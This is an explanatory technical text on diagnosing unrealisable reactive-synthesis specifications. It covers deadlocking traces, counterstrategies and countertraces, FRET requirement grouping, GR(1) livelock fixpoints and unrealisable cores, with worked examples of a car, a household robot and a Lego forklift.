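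In a test on 124 contracts, JSyn-vg solved all and JSyn solved 113. JSyn-vg was also faster, averaging 2.78 seconds to JSyn's 5.72.

Results on industrial specifications were more mixed. Mavridou and colleagues ran both algorithms on requirements for a flight control computer. JSyn proved them realisable in 53 seconds, while JSyn-vg had produced no result after 12 hours. On a benchmark from the aircraft industry, a system that monitors redundant signals, JSyn reported "unrealisable" after 3 seconds, but JSyn-vg proved the requirements realisable after 243 seconds. Because JSyn-vg is sound, JSyn's verdict was another false alarm. Mavridou and colleagues recommend using JSyn to prove quickly that a contract is realisable and JSyn-vg to establish that one is unrealisable.

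### Reading a deadlocking trace

*Realizability Checking of Contracts with Kind 2* (Larraz and Tinelli, 2022) describes a similar check added to Kind 2, an open-source model checker from the University of Iowa. The check largely follows JSyn-vg but can use the quantifier elimination built into standard solvers. When Kind 2 proves a contract unrealisable, it can print a deadlocking trace, a finite run that obeys every requirement until a last input for which no output satisfies them all.

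Larraz and colleagues acknowledge that only a counterstrategy fully explains why a contract is unrealisable. They show a single run instead because counterstrategies can be very large and hard to follow.

The *Contract Check* page of Kind 2's current manual explains how to read the output. If the trace has only one state, the input values in that state leave the system no permitted first output. Katis and colleagues' paper on JSyn illustrates contracts with a component that takes two numbers, x and y, and must set its output z to true if x ≤ y and to false if x ≥ y. The component can do this as long as the contract assumes that x and y differ. Without that assumption, a one-state trace might show x = 0, y = 0 and z = false. The equal inputs cause the failure, because they require z to be both true and false. The value shown for z is only a sample, and true would fail as well.

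In a longer trace, every state except the last satisfies the contract. The dead end is the second-to-last state, and the last state supplies the input that the system cannot answer. For the car that starts at (5,0), a trace in this format could look like this:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle comes closer (x) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Vehicle close behind (b) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
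| Speed (v) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gap (d) | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

It helps to start from the right. State 4 breaks R2 because the car slows down with a vehicle close behind. State 3, with a gap of 2 and a speed of 1, is the dead end, and the inputs in state 4 show what the environment does from it. No other speed would have worked, because at speed 1 or 2 the gap would fall below 1 and break R1.

Kind 2 also prints a set of conflicting constraints for the last state. According to Larraz and colleagues, the tool looks for a next state that violates as few guarantees as possible, and lists the ones it violates. For the car, the list could contain only R2. R1 is equally part of the conflict, but the sample state in the trace happens to satisfy it. A designer who sees a single requirement in the list should therefore work out what ruled out the other outputs.

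The trace also leaves out the car's other choices. For example, it doesn't show that the car would still fail if it answered the next input at state 2 with speed 2 instead of 1. The list also omits R3, which made the car drive off. Without R3, the car could stand still at (5,0) forever, so R3 is essential to the failure even though no state in the trace breaks it.

On request, Kind 2 tests whether an unrealisable contract is satisfiable. By default, it also tests whether an environment could meet the contract's assumptions, because a contract with assumptions no environment can meet would undermine a proof, just as an unrealisable one would. Kind 2's developer page, *Module Realizability*, lists "unknown" as a possible result and includes an error for cases where the tool fails to compute the trace or the conflict.

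### Structured English and independent groups in FRET

Few engineers write requirements as logical formulas, so NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) accepts them in a restricted form of English. One requirement for a machine that mixes liquids reads "when emergency_button the liquid_mixer shall immediately satisfy !valve_0", where the exclamation mark means "not". FRET translates each sentence into temporal logic and then into code that JKind or Kind 2 checks.

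Translation can lose part of a requirement. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) notes in its study of a dressing robot that FRET cannot yet check probabilities. If a requirement should hold with a certain probability, FRET therefore ignores that probability.

Before the check, FRET can split the requirements into independent groups. It draws a graph with one node per requirement and connects two nodes if their requirements share an output or an internal variable of the system. A shared input does not connect them. Requirements belong to the same group if a path connects them. The specification is realisable exactly when every group is, because the outputs chosen for one group can't interfere with those chosen for another.

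For this result to hold, the assumptions may refer to the inputs but not to the system's state, and each group must keep all of the assumptions. Mavridou and colleagues illustrate the second condition with an input i and two groups, one of which assumes i > 0 and the other i < 3. If each group kept only its own assumption, the first would have to handle i = 5, which the full specification rules out. FRET could then report a failure that the full specification does not have.

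For the liquid mixer, FRET divided 12 requirements into six groups and found one group unrealisable. That group contained three requirements, all about the same valve. The start button must open the valve if the liquid is still low, and the emergency button must close it. If someone presses both at once, no valve setting satisfies the requirements. The other nine requirements were in realisable groups, so they did not cause the conflict.

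It also saved a great deal of time on several industrial specifications. The table gives the times for JSyn-vg.

| Specification | Requirements | Groups | Checked as a whole | Checked by group | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot state machine | 13 | 3 | 1,525 s | 6.7 s | unrealisable |
| Control loop regulators | 10 | 5 | 99.5 s | 5.7 s | realisable |
| Flight control computer | 79 | 38 | none in 12 hours | 16.4 s | realisable |
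| Selection of actuator signals | 190 | 21 | none in 12 hours | 641 s | unrealisable |
| Infusion pump manager | 26 | 1 | 10.8 s | no division possible | unrealisable |

The way engineers write requirements affects these results. The flight control computer originally had nine requirements, most of them long lists of conditions joined by "and". FRET found seven groups, one of which JSyn-vg could not solve within 12 hours. After the researchers made each condition a separate requirement, the same check took 16 seconds. The infusion pump's requirements were short, but variables for the pump's operating mode linked them all.

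Dividing the specification into groups saved so much time partly because the solver was slow. FRET's developers later changed how JKind eliminates quantifiers, and the autopilot specification then took 0.6 seconds. Division does not help where the solver cannot handle the arithmetic. For another autopilot specification, FRET proved two of three groups realisable in under nine seconds, but could not check the third group because of formulas that multiply variables.

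Grouping also revealed a simple mistake in the requirements for selecting actuator signals. One group consisted of a single guarantee that mentioned only inputs. The system cannot influence its inputs, so it could never ensure that the guarantee held.

For an unrealisable group, FRET computes the smallest conflicting sets of requirements and a counterexample for each. It displays the conflicts in a circular diagram, with requirements on one side, conflicts on the other, and coloured bands connecting each conflict to its requirements. The user can select one conflict and hide the rest.

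In *Capture, Analyze, Diagnose*, Katis, Mavridou and colleagues quote in plain English two requirements that conflict in the autopilot state machine. If the pilot is in control and the sensor data is good, the autopilot must switch from manoeuvre to standby and stay there for five time steps. If the system is "supported" and the data is good, it must switch from manoeuvre to transition within five steps. When all three inputs are true during a manoeuvre, the autopilot cannot meet both requirements.

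FRET can replay the counterexample in a simulator, which plots the inputs over time and shows at each step whether each requirement holds. The user can then change an input and see the effect. This partly makes up for having only one trace, because the user can look for other input sequences that cause the same conflict.

Katis and colleagues compared six requirements tools. Spectra and RATSY accept liveness requirements, but only for finite-state systems, while FRET, AGREE and SpeAR can handle infinite-state systems but not liveness. AGREE and SpeAR also rely on JKind's induction, so an engineer who gets an "unrealisable" result from either should check that the trace isn't a false alarm.

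### Asking why synthesis removed a state

Tools for supervisory control, a branch of control engineering, start instead from automata that describe everything a machine can do. The engineer supplies these automata together with requirements, and synthesis deletes states and transitions until only acceptable behaviour remains. The controller can block controllable events, such as starting a motor, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a sensor switching on. If an uncontrollable event leads from one state to a deleted state, synthesis must delete the first state as well. If it deletes the initial state, no controller is left.

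The Eclipse toolkit ESCET can record these deletions in a file, and Eclipse's *Event-based synthesis analysis* describes a tool for searching it. The engineer can pick any state and see whether synthesis kept it, which transitions it lost and which requirement removed each one. If a transition was removed only because it led to a deleted state, the engineer can click through to that state and inspect it the same way. The tool also identifies states that synthesis deleted because no path led from them to a state the designer marked as a goal.

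In one example, synthesis left no controller. ESCET's report on the initial state, state 0, shows a chain of deletions. A requirement removed state 24, which led to the removal of state 9, then state 2, and finally state 0. Kind 2's trace for an unrealisable contract also connects the initial state to the place where the requirements fail, but ESCET's chain gives a reason for each deletion. A chain suffices because a single uncontrollable event can be enough to get a state deleted. But in the car's game, the system replies to every input, so an explanation of why (4,1) is losing has to cover both speeds the car could choose.

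Long chains are hard to read, so by default the tool displays only five states and leaves out the middle. The tool has no information about a state if synthesis met a bad state on every path to it.

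## How the environment forces the system into a dead end

A designer has good reason to doubt that the car has already lost at (5,0), because the car is standing still with the largest possible gap. A deadlocking trace shows one way to fail from there, but the designer can object that a better controller would have picked a different speed. To answer that objection, an explanation must cover every choice the controller has.

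### Counterstrategies and countertraces

A counterstrategy, the environment's rule for defeating every possible system, covers them all. Its next input can depend on what the system has done so far. If xₜ and yₜ are the input and output at step t, the rule has the form

xₜ = c(y₀, …, yₜ₋₁).

The current output yₜ does not appear on the right because the environment moves first.

A countertrace is a fixed input sequence that causes every system to violate the specification, whatever the system outputs. It is a counterstrategy that does not depend on those outputs, so a designer can read it from start to finish like an ordinary test case.

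The car has a countertrace. In the first step, x must be 0 because the assumptions do not let the obstacle come closer while the car is standing still. R3 makes the car drive off. The environment then chooses x = 1 and b = 1 twice, which defeats every choice of speed.

| Step | Input | Possible states before the step | What the car can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 0, b = 0 | (5,0) | w = 1: (4,1) |
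| 2 | x = 1, b = 1 | (4,1) | w = 1: (2,1); w = 2: (1,2) |
| 3 | x = 1, b = 1 | (2,1) or (1,2) | nothing |

Whichever speed the car chooses in step 2, it reaches a dead end, and the same input defeats it in both.

The deadlocking trace for the car in Kind 2's format had the same inputs, but a trace of this kind does not show whether its inputs defeat every system.

Some unrealisable specifications have no countertrace. An example is □(y ↔ ○x), which requires each output to equal the next input. For any fixed input sequence, some system satisfies the specification by outputting the same values one step earlier, so no fixed sequence defeats every system. A very short counterstrategy still exists, in which the environment always makes the next input the opposite of the last output.

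For this formula, two input sequences are enough to make every controller fail. Both start with 0, then one continues with 0 and the other with 1. The controller must choose its first output before it can tell them apart, and either choice fails on one of the two sequences. A designer would need to see both to be convinced that the formula is unrealisable, since each sequence makes only some controllers fail.

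With liveness requirements, even a finite set of input sequences may be too small to defeat every controller. Suppose the output has to equal the next input only from some step onwards. Given any finite list of input sequences, a controller can wait until it can tell which one it is receiving, then predict every later input correctly. Kress-Gazit and Torfah use this argument to explain why tools compute counterstrategies. The rule "send the opposite of the last output" still defeats every controller, and it can generate infinitely many input sequences.

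Terms vary between papers. For instance, *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) makes a similar distinction between "unconditional" strategies and "conditional" ones, which depend on the system's earlier moves.

### Playing the system and losing

Könighofer and colleagues proposed in 2009 that designers play against the counterstrategy to try out the system they had in mind and find its flaw.

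An extension of the synthesis tool Anzu reverses the usual roles, so that the tool plays the environment and the designer plays the system. The tool takes its inputs from the counterstrategy, and the designer tries to answer each one with outputs that meet the specification. The designer is bound to lose, but each loss rules out another idea about how the system could work.

In the car example, a designer might expect the car to brake early. At (4,1), with x = 1 and b = 1, the designer would try to brake by choosing speed 0 and find that R2 forbids it. Speed 1 leads to (2,1) and a loss in the next step, and speed 2 leads to (1,2) and also a loss. The designer has no other speeds to try.

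Larger specifications allow too many games for the designer to play them all, so the tool also draws a graph that summarises every possible play against the counterstrategy. Each vertex is a game state paired with the counterstrategy's memory, and each edge is a permitted move. Könighofer and colleagues call the graph a "cheat sheet" because the designer can look up how the environment will respond and skip moves that obviously fail. The car's graph has only four vertices: (5,0), (4,1), (2,1) and (1,2).

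If the tool has found a countertrace, the designer plays against that instead. *Debugging Formal Specifications*, a later version of the work by Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem, describes this game in RATSY, a requirements tool with a graphical interface. RATSY shows the whole countertrace before the game begins, so the designer knows every input in advance but still loses. It plots the signals over time and uses colours to distinguish the values that the designer chose freely from those that had no alternative. After a loss, the designer can go back to the free choices and try something else.

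Other tools adopted similar games. *Counter Play-Out* (2013) lets engineers play the role of the system in specifications written as scenarios. The toolset in *Spectra* (2019) can print a counterstrategy as text, simulate it interactively, or compute a symbolic summary of it.

### Searching for a countertrace

Könighofer and colleagues wanted to give designers a countertrace whenever possible, but an exact test for whether one exists can require exponentially more states than the original game. They considered this impractical, so they used a quicker heuristic that may miss a countertrace.

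The heuristic starts from a counterstrategy, which may allow several inputs in the same state. It then keeps track of every state the play could have reached, without knowing what the system chose:

1. Begin with a set that contains only the initial state.
2. Pick an input that the counterstrategy allows in every state of the set. If there is none, give up.
3. Replace the set with all the states that could come next, whatever the system outputs.
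4. Repeat from step 2 until the new set lies inside an earlier one. From then on, repeat the inputs chosen since that earlier set for ever.

Strictly speaking, the sets contain pairs of a state and a memory value. The last step is valid because an input that works for every state in a set also works for every state in any of its subsets.

For the car, the set of states after two steps is {(2,1), (1,2)}. Any input makes the car fail at (1,2), but only x = 1 with b = 1 leaves it without a reply at (2,1). The heuristic chooses this input because it makes the car fail in both states, which completes the countertrace.

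For □(y ↔ ○x), the heuristic stops after the first output because no single next input works for both possible outputs. The counterstrategy must set the next input to 1 if the output was 0, and to 0 if it was 1.

The heuristic can also fail to find a countertrace that exists, because the counterstrategy it starts from may leave out some winning inputs. Suppose the car's counterstrategy allowed only x = 0 and b = 0 at (1,2). That choice wins from (1,2), but it would leave no input in common with (2,1), so the search would fail. A poor choice of input in step 2 can also make the search fail later, although the tool could go back and try another input.

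An example about two philosophers shows how the search ends in a loop. A controller decides when each philosopher may eat. It must not let a hungry philosopher starve for ever or let anyone eat poisoned food. The only assumption is that the food is either always poisoned or never poisoned. The counterstrategy first poisons the food, and the controller's reply puts the game in one of two states. Only one input is allowed by the counterstrategy in both states. It makes the first philosopher hungry and keeps the food poisoned. This input leads back to the same two states, so the heuristic repeats it for ever, and the controller must either starve the philosopher or serve poisoned food.

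In the worst case, the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of states and memory values. Most of the countertraces in the experiments were shorter than ten steps.

### Results on planted faults

The 2009 experiments used 17 unrealisable versions of two hardware specifications, one for a bus arbiter and one for a buffer that passes data from several senders to two receivers. The smallest had 90 properties over 22 signals, and the largest had 6,004 properties over 218 signals.

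The heuristic found a countertrace in 13 of the 17 cases, which Könighofer and colleagues report as about 80%. They then used an algorithm called delta debugging to remove the guarantees and outputs irrelevant to the failure. After this minimisation, the heuristic found a countertrace in every case except one, where the minimisation ran out of time. The graphs of possible plays also became much smaller. The largest, for an arbiter serving six devices, shrank from 715 vertices to 5.

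One example from the bus arbiter shows what designers gain from a countertrace. The arbiter serves two devices, and a fictitious designer adds the requirement that a signal called START must stay off as long as a certain input keeps changing. The specification becomes unrealisable. Minimisation removes 90% of the 66 guarantees, and three remain besides the new one:

- The first device has the bus at the start.
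- The bus can change hands only when START is on.
- The second device must not keep requesting the bus for ever without getting it.

In the countertrace, the input keeps changing and the second device keeps requesting the bus. START therefore has to stay off, so the bus stays with its current owner and the second device waits forever. The designer can follow this in a minute or two because it involves four requirements and one input sequence.

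These figures come from faults that the researchers planted in realisable specifications by removing an assumption, adding a goal or adding a restriction. In conference slides, Robert Könighofer (2009) describes one such fault, made by deleting the assumption that the bus becomes free again and again. Faults that arise during real design work may be harder to isolate, and Könighofer and colleagues said they still planned to test the method on some. They also did not test the explanations on people. Their "subjective impression" was that countertraces are far easier to understand than counterstrategies, and they used the number of vertices in the graph to indicate how hard a failure is to understand.

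Success rates fell in the later version of the study, which used 30 planted faults. The heuristic found countertraces in 60% of cases before minimisation and 80% after. Minimisation still helped in most cases, but it made the graph larger for three of the bus arbiters, in one case from 7 vertices to 63. This can happen because removing a guarantee gives the system more permitted moves, so there can be more plays to draw.

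### The forklift that acknowledged twice

In *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) wrote a specification for a small Lego robot that picks up cargo at one station and delivers it to another, avoids obstacles and stops when someone presses an emergency button. New features often made the specification unrealisable. In many of these cases, they came to understand the problem by playing the moves they intended the forklift to make against a counterstrategy.

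One fault was much harder to find. In the first version of the robot, the controller waited two seconds after every step so that the motors could finish. In the second version, it ran about twenty times a second, so it needed to know when the fork had stopped moving. Maoz and Ringert added an input through which the lift motor acknowledges that it has finished, and an assumption that an acknowledgement arrives only while the controller is waiting for one. These additions made the specification unrealisable.

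The counterstrategy had 3,735 states. The tool generated a Java program for exploring it interactively, but the program was too large to compile. Trying to print the counterstrategy together with the moves the safety requirements ruled out used up all the memory. Cutting the specification down first was not easy either, because the fork, the wheels and the sensors all depended on one another.

Maoz and Ringert eventually worked through a text printout by hand, following long chains of nearly identical states until the forklift had reached a station and lifted its cargo. The environment then acknowledged the lift twice in a row. Each acknowledgement switched a variable between "loaded" and "not loaded", so the second one marked the forklift as empty just after it had picked up its cargo. The assumption should have prevented this, but the variable for "waiting" changed one step too late. Adding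 a condition that forbids two acknowledgements in a row solved the problem.

The fault was one missing condition, and the event that revealed it took two steps. But the counterstrategy was larger than the 2,888-state controller that Maoz and Ringert obtained after the correction. The size of a counterstrategy is a poor guide to the size of the mistake, because a counterstrategy has to cover everything the system might do on the way to the failure, including the long drive to the station.

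Even a counterstrategy with a few hundred states can be too large for people to use. *Using Reactive Synthesis* (Ma'ayan and Maoz, 2023) followed 20 students who spent a semester writing specifications for robots and traffic lights with Spectra. No faults were planted, yet 12% of the specifications they saved were unrealisable. One team computed a counterstrategy with more than 200 states, found it too difficult to follow and decided to "change tactics". Several teams found Spectra's analysis tools helpful, although the clearest success they described came from a list of clashing requirements.

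The students were new to synthesis, and experts might cope with a few hundred states. But the forklift's builders were experts with their own tools, and they succeeded only by patiently reading a very long printout.

### Counterstrategies written by reasoning models

Synthesis tools compute a counterstrategy by solving the whole game. *Natural Synthesis* (May 2026) tested a different approach, in which a large language model writes the solution and a separate program checks it. This works well for counterstrategies because checking one takes much less computation than finding one.

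The researchers gave the models specifications from the 2025 reactive synthesis competition, after removing names and comments that might give away the answer. The models had to decide whether each specification was realisable and then write a module in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. The module implemented the system if the specification was realisable. Otherwise, the model swapped the inputs and outputs and wrote a module that implemented the environment as a counterstrategy.

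A model checker, a program that examines every possible run, then tested the module. An environment module passed only if every run kept the assumptions and broke at least one guarantee, whatever the system's outputs. If the module failed, the model received a run that showed the error and tried again.

| Solver | Solved at first attempt | Solved after two rounds of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,467 |
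| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,355 |
| ltlsynt, the competition's winner | 1,297 | – |

GPT-5.5 solved 92% of the 1,586 specifications, and the best conventional tool solved 82%. Of the 1,392 that GPT-5.5 solved at the first attempt, 752 were unrealisable. The competition's records listed only 419 specifications as unrealisable and left the status of many others open. The totals could be higher, because the model checker ran out of time on many modules.

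The models needed to reason at length to do this. With its reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 solved only 123 specifications.

The check has to respect the order of turns. If the system moves second, an environment module must choose the input before it sees the system's output for the same step. Otherwise it could "defeat" a system that only has to copy the input. The prompt in *Natural Synthesis* tells the model to swap inputs and outputs but does not mention this rule, so anyone who reuses the prompt should make sure the check enforces it.

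A counterstrategy in Verilog may also be easier to read than a list of states. For □(y ↔ ○x), the module only has to store the last output and send its opposite, and a programmer would see at once why no system can win. The forklift's long chains of similar states might shrink to a few lines that wait for the cargo and then acknowledge twice. *Natural Synthesis* measured only whether the modules were correct, so it is not yet known whether engineers would find them easier to follow.

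## When the system stays safe but cannot reach its goal

The car from the fifteen-state example can meet its specification from (2,0) by standing still for ever. Suppose the designer adds the guarantee □◇(v ≥ 1), which requires the car to be moving infinitely often. The specification is now unrealisable from (2,0), because driving off takes the car to the dead end (1,1) and standing still for ever violates the new guarantee. The marking procedure still leaves (2,0) unmarked, because the environment cannot force the car to drive off. A tool that searched only for dead ends and states from which the environment can force one would find nothing wrong with the initial state.

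### Deadlock and livelock

*Explaining Impossible High-Level Robot Behaviors* (Raman and Kress-Gazit) distinguishes two kinds of failure in specifications for robots that move between rooms. In a deadlock, the environment can force the robot into a state from which no move meets the safety requirements. In a livelock, the robot can keep moving forever, but the environment can prevent it from reaching one of its goals. The goals are the "infinitely often" guarantees of a GR(1) specification.

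Both kinds occur in specifications that no run can satisfy and in those that fail only in some environments. Raman and Kress-Gazit use "unrealisable" only for the second group, so the table shows the difference. Its examples come from the same paper and from *Unsynthesizable Cores* (Raman and Kress-Gazit, 2014).

| | Deadlock | Livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiable | A robot that is not hiding must hide at the next step. A robot that is hiding must both keep hiding and stop. | A robot must patrol all rooms, but the workspace has two parts with no way between them. |
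| Satisfiable but unrealisable | A robot starts in room r5. If it senses a person, it must stay where it is and must not be in r5. | A robot must patrol all rooms, but the environment can close a door that connects two parts of the workspace. |

In the bottom row, the first robot is fine as long as nobody appears, and the second can patrol as long as the door stays open.

Deleting one assumption can produce a deadlock. In *Automated Feedback For Unachievable High-Level Robot Behaviors*, Raman and Kress-Gazit describe a fire-fighting robot with a working controller of 216 states, then delete the assumption that it never senses a person on the porch. When the robot senses a person, it must radio for help and stay where it is, but another rule forbids it to stay on the porch unless it is carrying something. If it senses a person there while carrying nothing, it has no permitted move.

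Raman and Kress-Gazit built their analysis into LTLMoP, an open-source toolkit for planning robot missions. The toolkit first tests whether the environment can force a deadlock. If the environment cannot, the toolkit removes all the goals, adds them back one at a time and reports the goal at which synthesis first fails.

The goal that the toolkit identifies as the cause depends on the order in which it adds the goals. Suppose a robot can drop from an upper level to a lower one but cannot climb back, and it must visit both levels infinitely often. If it starts on the upper level, it can meet either goal alone but not both, so the toolkit would identify whichever goal it added second.

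### A region the robot cannot leave

Another of Raman and Kress-Gazit's robots works in a house with six areas. The deck is next to the bedroom and the kitchen, and the porch is next to the kitchen and the living room. The living room also connects to the bedroom, and the dining room lies between the living room and the kitchen. The robot starts on the deck and must visit the porch infinitely often. It must not be in the kitchen while it senses a person, or in the living room while it senses fire. The specification assumes that it never senses both at once.

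The environment wins by keeping the robot from ever reaching the porch. When the robot is on the deck, the environment shows it a person, which closes the kitchen. When the robot is in the bedroom, the environment shows it a fire, which closes the living room. The robot can still stay where it is or move between the deck and the bedroom.

An explanation of this failure has to cover the deck and the bedroom together and name the goal that lies outside them. A designer who looks only at the deck will see a route to the porch through the bedroom and living room, and one who looks only at the bedroom will see that the robot can return to the deck and try the kitchen.

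The formal definitions show the same contrast. For a state q of a counterstrategy, let next(q) be the set of states that the system can move to after the environment's input. Then, adapted slightly from Raman and Kress-Gazit, the conditions are:

- Deadlock: there is a state q with next(q) = ∅.
- Livelock: there are a non-empty set C and a goal such that every state q in C fails to satisfy the goal, and ∅ ≠ next(q) ⊆ C.

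The original livelock condition does not require next(q) to be non-empty. Without this added requirement, a dead end outside the goal would also count as a livelock, because the empty set is a subset of every set.

A finite run cannot show a livelock either, because the robot might still reach the porch later. Raman and Kress-Gazit note that a finite set of move sequences may be enough to show a deadlock, but showing a livelock may require an exhaustive set. They therefore let the user play the robot on a map, with the forbidden rooms in black. After moving to the bedroom and back, the user faces the same situation again, which suggests that the robot will never get out.

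One such loop shows only one way the user could play. The user could also wait on the deck, and the environment would then have to keep showing a person. If it alternated between person and fire, a robot that waited for one step would find the kitchen open. No fixed input sequence works in this house, because after the first step the robot may be in either room, and the next input can close only one of the two exits.

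Other livelocks do have a countertrace. In *Unsynthesizable Cores*, a robot starts at the left end of a hallway and must visit the right end, but it may not be in room r5 while it senses a person. If the person sensor stays on forever, r5 is blocked as if by a closed door, and the robot can move only among the first four rooms.

### The environment's winning region in GR(1)

A tool finds these regions with three nested fixpoints. Könighofer and colleagues derived the formula by taking the complement of the system's winning region, which Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar had defined in 2006. Let pᵢ be the set of states that satisfy the i-th "infinitely often" assumption, and qⱼ the set that satisfy the j-th goal. As before, F(Z) contains the states from which the environment can force the play into Z in one step or leave the system without a reply. The environment's winning region is then

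W = μZ. ⋃ⱼ νY. ⋂ᵢ μX. (¬qⱼ ∪ F(Z)) ∩ F(Y) ∩ (pᵢ ∪ F(X)).

It is easiest to read from the inside out:

- μX collects the states from which the environment can bring about pᵢ in finitely many steps. The environment needs this because it wins only if it keeps its assumptions. The fixpoint is the least one, so a path that never arrives does not count.
- ⋂ᵢ requires this for every assumption, so that the environment can satisfy them in turn, over and over again.
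- νY keeps the play inside the region for ever. This fixpoint is the greatest one because the environment has no final state to reach.
- ⋃ⱼ lets the environment pick the goal to block. One is enough.
- μZ lets the system reach the blocked goal if the environment can then force the play into a part of the region that an earlier round has already added. This can happen only finitely often.

Dead ends belong to F(∅), so they satisfy all three brackets from the first round.

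The house example has no "infinitely often" assumptions, so pᵢ can stand for all states and only νY needs to be computed. The sensors' current values do not affect the robot's next move, so the table lists only rooms.

| Round | Rooms still in Y | Reason for the removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | all six | – |
| 1 | deck, bedroom, dining room, living room, kitchen | The porch is the goal. |
| 2 | deck, bedroom, dining room | From the living room or the kitchen, the robot can step onto the porch. |
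| 3 | deck, bedroom | From the dining room, the robot can enter the living room or the kitchen, and the environment can close only one. |

Round four removes nothing, and further rounds of Z add nothing. The region is the deck and the bedroom, and the robot starts in it, so the specification is unrealisable. *INPROVF* (2025), a paper on repairing robot controllers, states the test in terms of the system's winning states, which must include every initial state and at least one state for every goal. Here the winning states include the porch but not the deck.

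The innermost fixpoint matters once the designer adds an assumption such as "infinitely often, both sensors are off". A robot can then wait on the deck until the environment switches both sensors off, as it eventually must, and enter the kitchen at that step. The region becomes empty and the specification becomes realisable.

The robot with two levels shows what the outer fixpoint adds. The first round of Z finds the lower level, from which the robot can never reach the upper one. The second round adds the upper level, where the environment can keep the robot from the lower goal unless the robot drops to the lower level, where the environment has already won.

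The blocked goal may therefore change during a play. Könighofer and colleagues' game shows the designer which goal is currently blocked, so that the designer can concentrate on reaching it. They warn that the designer may reach it and still lose, because the environment then moves the play into an earlier round of Z and picks another goal to block. Besides the current state, the counterstrategy has to store only which goal it is blocking and which assumption it must satisfy next. On their 17 specifications with planted faults, the tool took between 0.2 and 683 seconds to compute the region.

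### Grouping the states of a counterstrategy

"The deck or the bedroom" is a short description because the house is small. The counterstrategy for Maoz and Ringert's forklift was far too large to take in at a glance. A year after that work was published, Kuvent, Maoz and Ringert (2017) proposed a more compact form in *A Symbolic Justice Violations Transition System for Unrealizable GR(1) Specifications*. It groups the states of a counterstrategy and labels the groups with invariants, which are conditions that hold throughout a group. The invariants show how the environment forces the system to violate a justice condition, which is another name for an "infinitely often" condition.

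For the robot in the hallway, one group would be enough. Its invariant could be "the robot senses a person and is in one of the first four rooms", and the designer would see that the goal is not among those rooms. If the robot could also switch ten lamps on and off freely, a counterstrategy that listed every state would grow from 4 states to 4,096, but the invariant would stay the same because the lamps have nothing to do with the failure.

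The tool computes the groups as formulas, without first listing the individual states. Kuvent and colleagues tested it on 14 unrealisable specifications for Lego robots and on benchmarks from earlier papers. They report that ordinary counterstrategies often contain thousands of states, and that the Justice Violations Transition System (JVTS) is much smaller in most cases. It is also faster to compute. They call it only "faster" in the accepted manuscript's abstract, but "orders of magnitude faster" in the abstract on their website.

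Grouping helps "in most cases", but it saves little for some specifications. Size also doesn't fully measure reading effort, since a single group may need a long formula as its invariant. Kuvent and colleagues partly address this with an interactive play, in which the engineer can step through the groups or ask for concrete states. In *Symbolic Repairs for GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Ringert also use the JVTS, the symbolic summary in the *Spectra* toolset, to derive new assumptions.

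### Replacing goals with deadlines

A designer might want the robot to reach the porch within a time limit, rather than just "eventually". If the specification required a visit at least every ten steps, the goal would become a safety requirement, and the livelock would become a deadlock.

The designer could then use tools such as FRET, which do not accept liveness requirements, to check the specification and produce a deadlocking trace. Finite evidence would also be enough to show that the specification is unrealisable. Kress-Gazit and Torfah point out that, for safety properties, a tool can compute a finite set of finite input sequences that together defeat every system.

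But the dead ends would explain less than the region does. In the house, the state would need a counter for the steps left until the robot must be on the porch. With one step left, the deck, the bedroom and the dining room are all dead ends, because none of them is next to the porch. The dining room isn't part of the real problem, since a robot that starts there with two steps left can always reach the porch in time. The deck and the bedroom are losing however many steps are left, but a single trace would not show this. It would end after ten steps in one of the two rooms, and the designer might conclude that the robot needed an eleventh step.

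A deadline that is too short produces a wrong explanation. The porch is two moves from the deck, so a deadline of one step makes the specification unrealisable even if the robot never senses anything. Raman and Kress-Gazit had the same problem when searching for the cause of a livelock over a fixed number of steps. For the hallway, a search over eight steps or fewer gave only the map as the cause, because the robot could not have reached the goal in that time. The explanation included the rule about people in r5 only when the search covered nine or more steps. As a rule of thumb, they suggest setting the number of steps to the greatest distance between two states of the counterstrategy. In the hallway that distance is three, so the search would again give only the map as the cause.

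If a specification has one goal and no "infinitely often" assumptions, a deadline of as many steps as there are states is always long enough, because a winning controller never has to visit a state twice on its way to the goal. But ten Boolean variables give 1,024 states, and the counter can multiply that number by as much as the length of the deadline.

With "infinitely often" assumptions, there may be no deadline that the system can always meet. The forklift in *Spectra* has to keep delivering cargo unless something blocks it. The specification assumes that the lift motor acknowledges each command after a finite time, but it sets no limit on that time. The environment could therefore delay the acknowledgement past any deadline the designer chose for a delivery.

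The designer would therefore have to put a time limit on the motor as well. The controller runs about twenty times a second, so a limit of two seconds would be 40 steps. This assumption is stronger than the original, and the controller's guarantees would no longer hold if a weak battery slowed the lift beyond this limit.

When a task has its own deadline, as with the autopilot that must leave its manoeuvre within five steps, the designer should write that deadline into the specification. If the deadline was added only to get a trace, the designer should repeat the check with a longer deadline and see whether the tool still reports the same requirements as the cause.

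## Which requirements clash, and where

Tools identify the requirements behind a failure in two ways. Some list the requirements that together leave no permitted output at a single dead end. Others look for an unrealisable core, a set of guarantees that is unrealisable from the initial state but becomes realisable if any one of them is removed. Both produce a short list of requirements, so a designer can easily mistake one for the other.

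### The car's core and its dead ends

For the car that starts at (5,0), the core is R1, R2 and R3. Removing any one of them makes the specification realisable:

- Without R1, which keeps the gap at 1 or more, the car may hit the obstacle, so it can simply drive on.
- Without R2, which stops it from slowing down in front of a close vehicle, it can brake to a halt after every move until it stands at a gap of 1 or 2.
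- Without R3, which makes it drive off when it has room, it can stay at (5,0) for ever.

The dead ends give different lists.

| Where | Requirements that leave no way out |
|---|---|
| (2,1) and (3,2) | R1 and R2 |
| (1,1), (1,2) and (2,2) | R1 alone, because even the hardest braking leaves the gap below 1 |
| The whole specification, from (5,0) | R1, R2 and R3 |

None of the dead ends' lists includes R3, because R3 applies only to a stationary car, and a stationary car is never in a dead end. The lists from all five dead ends contain only R1 and R2, which are realisable together because the car can stay parked.

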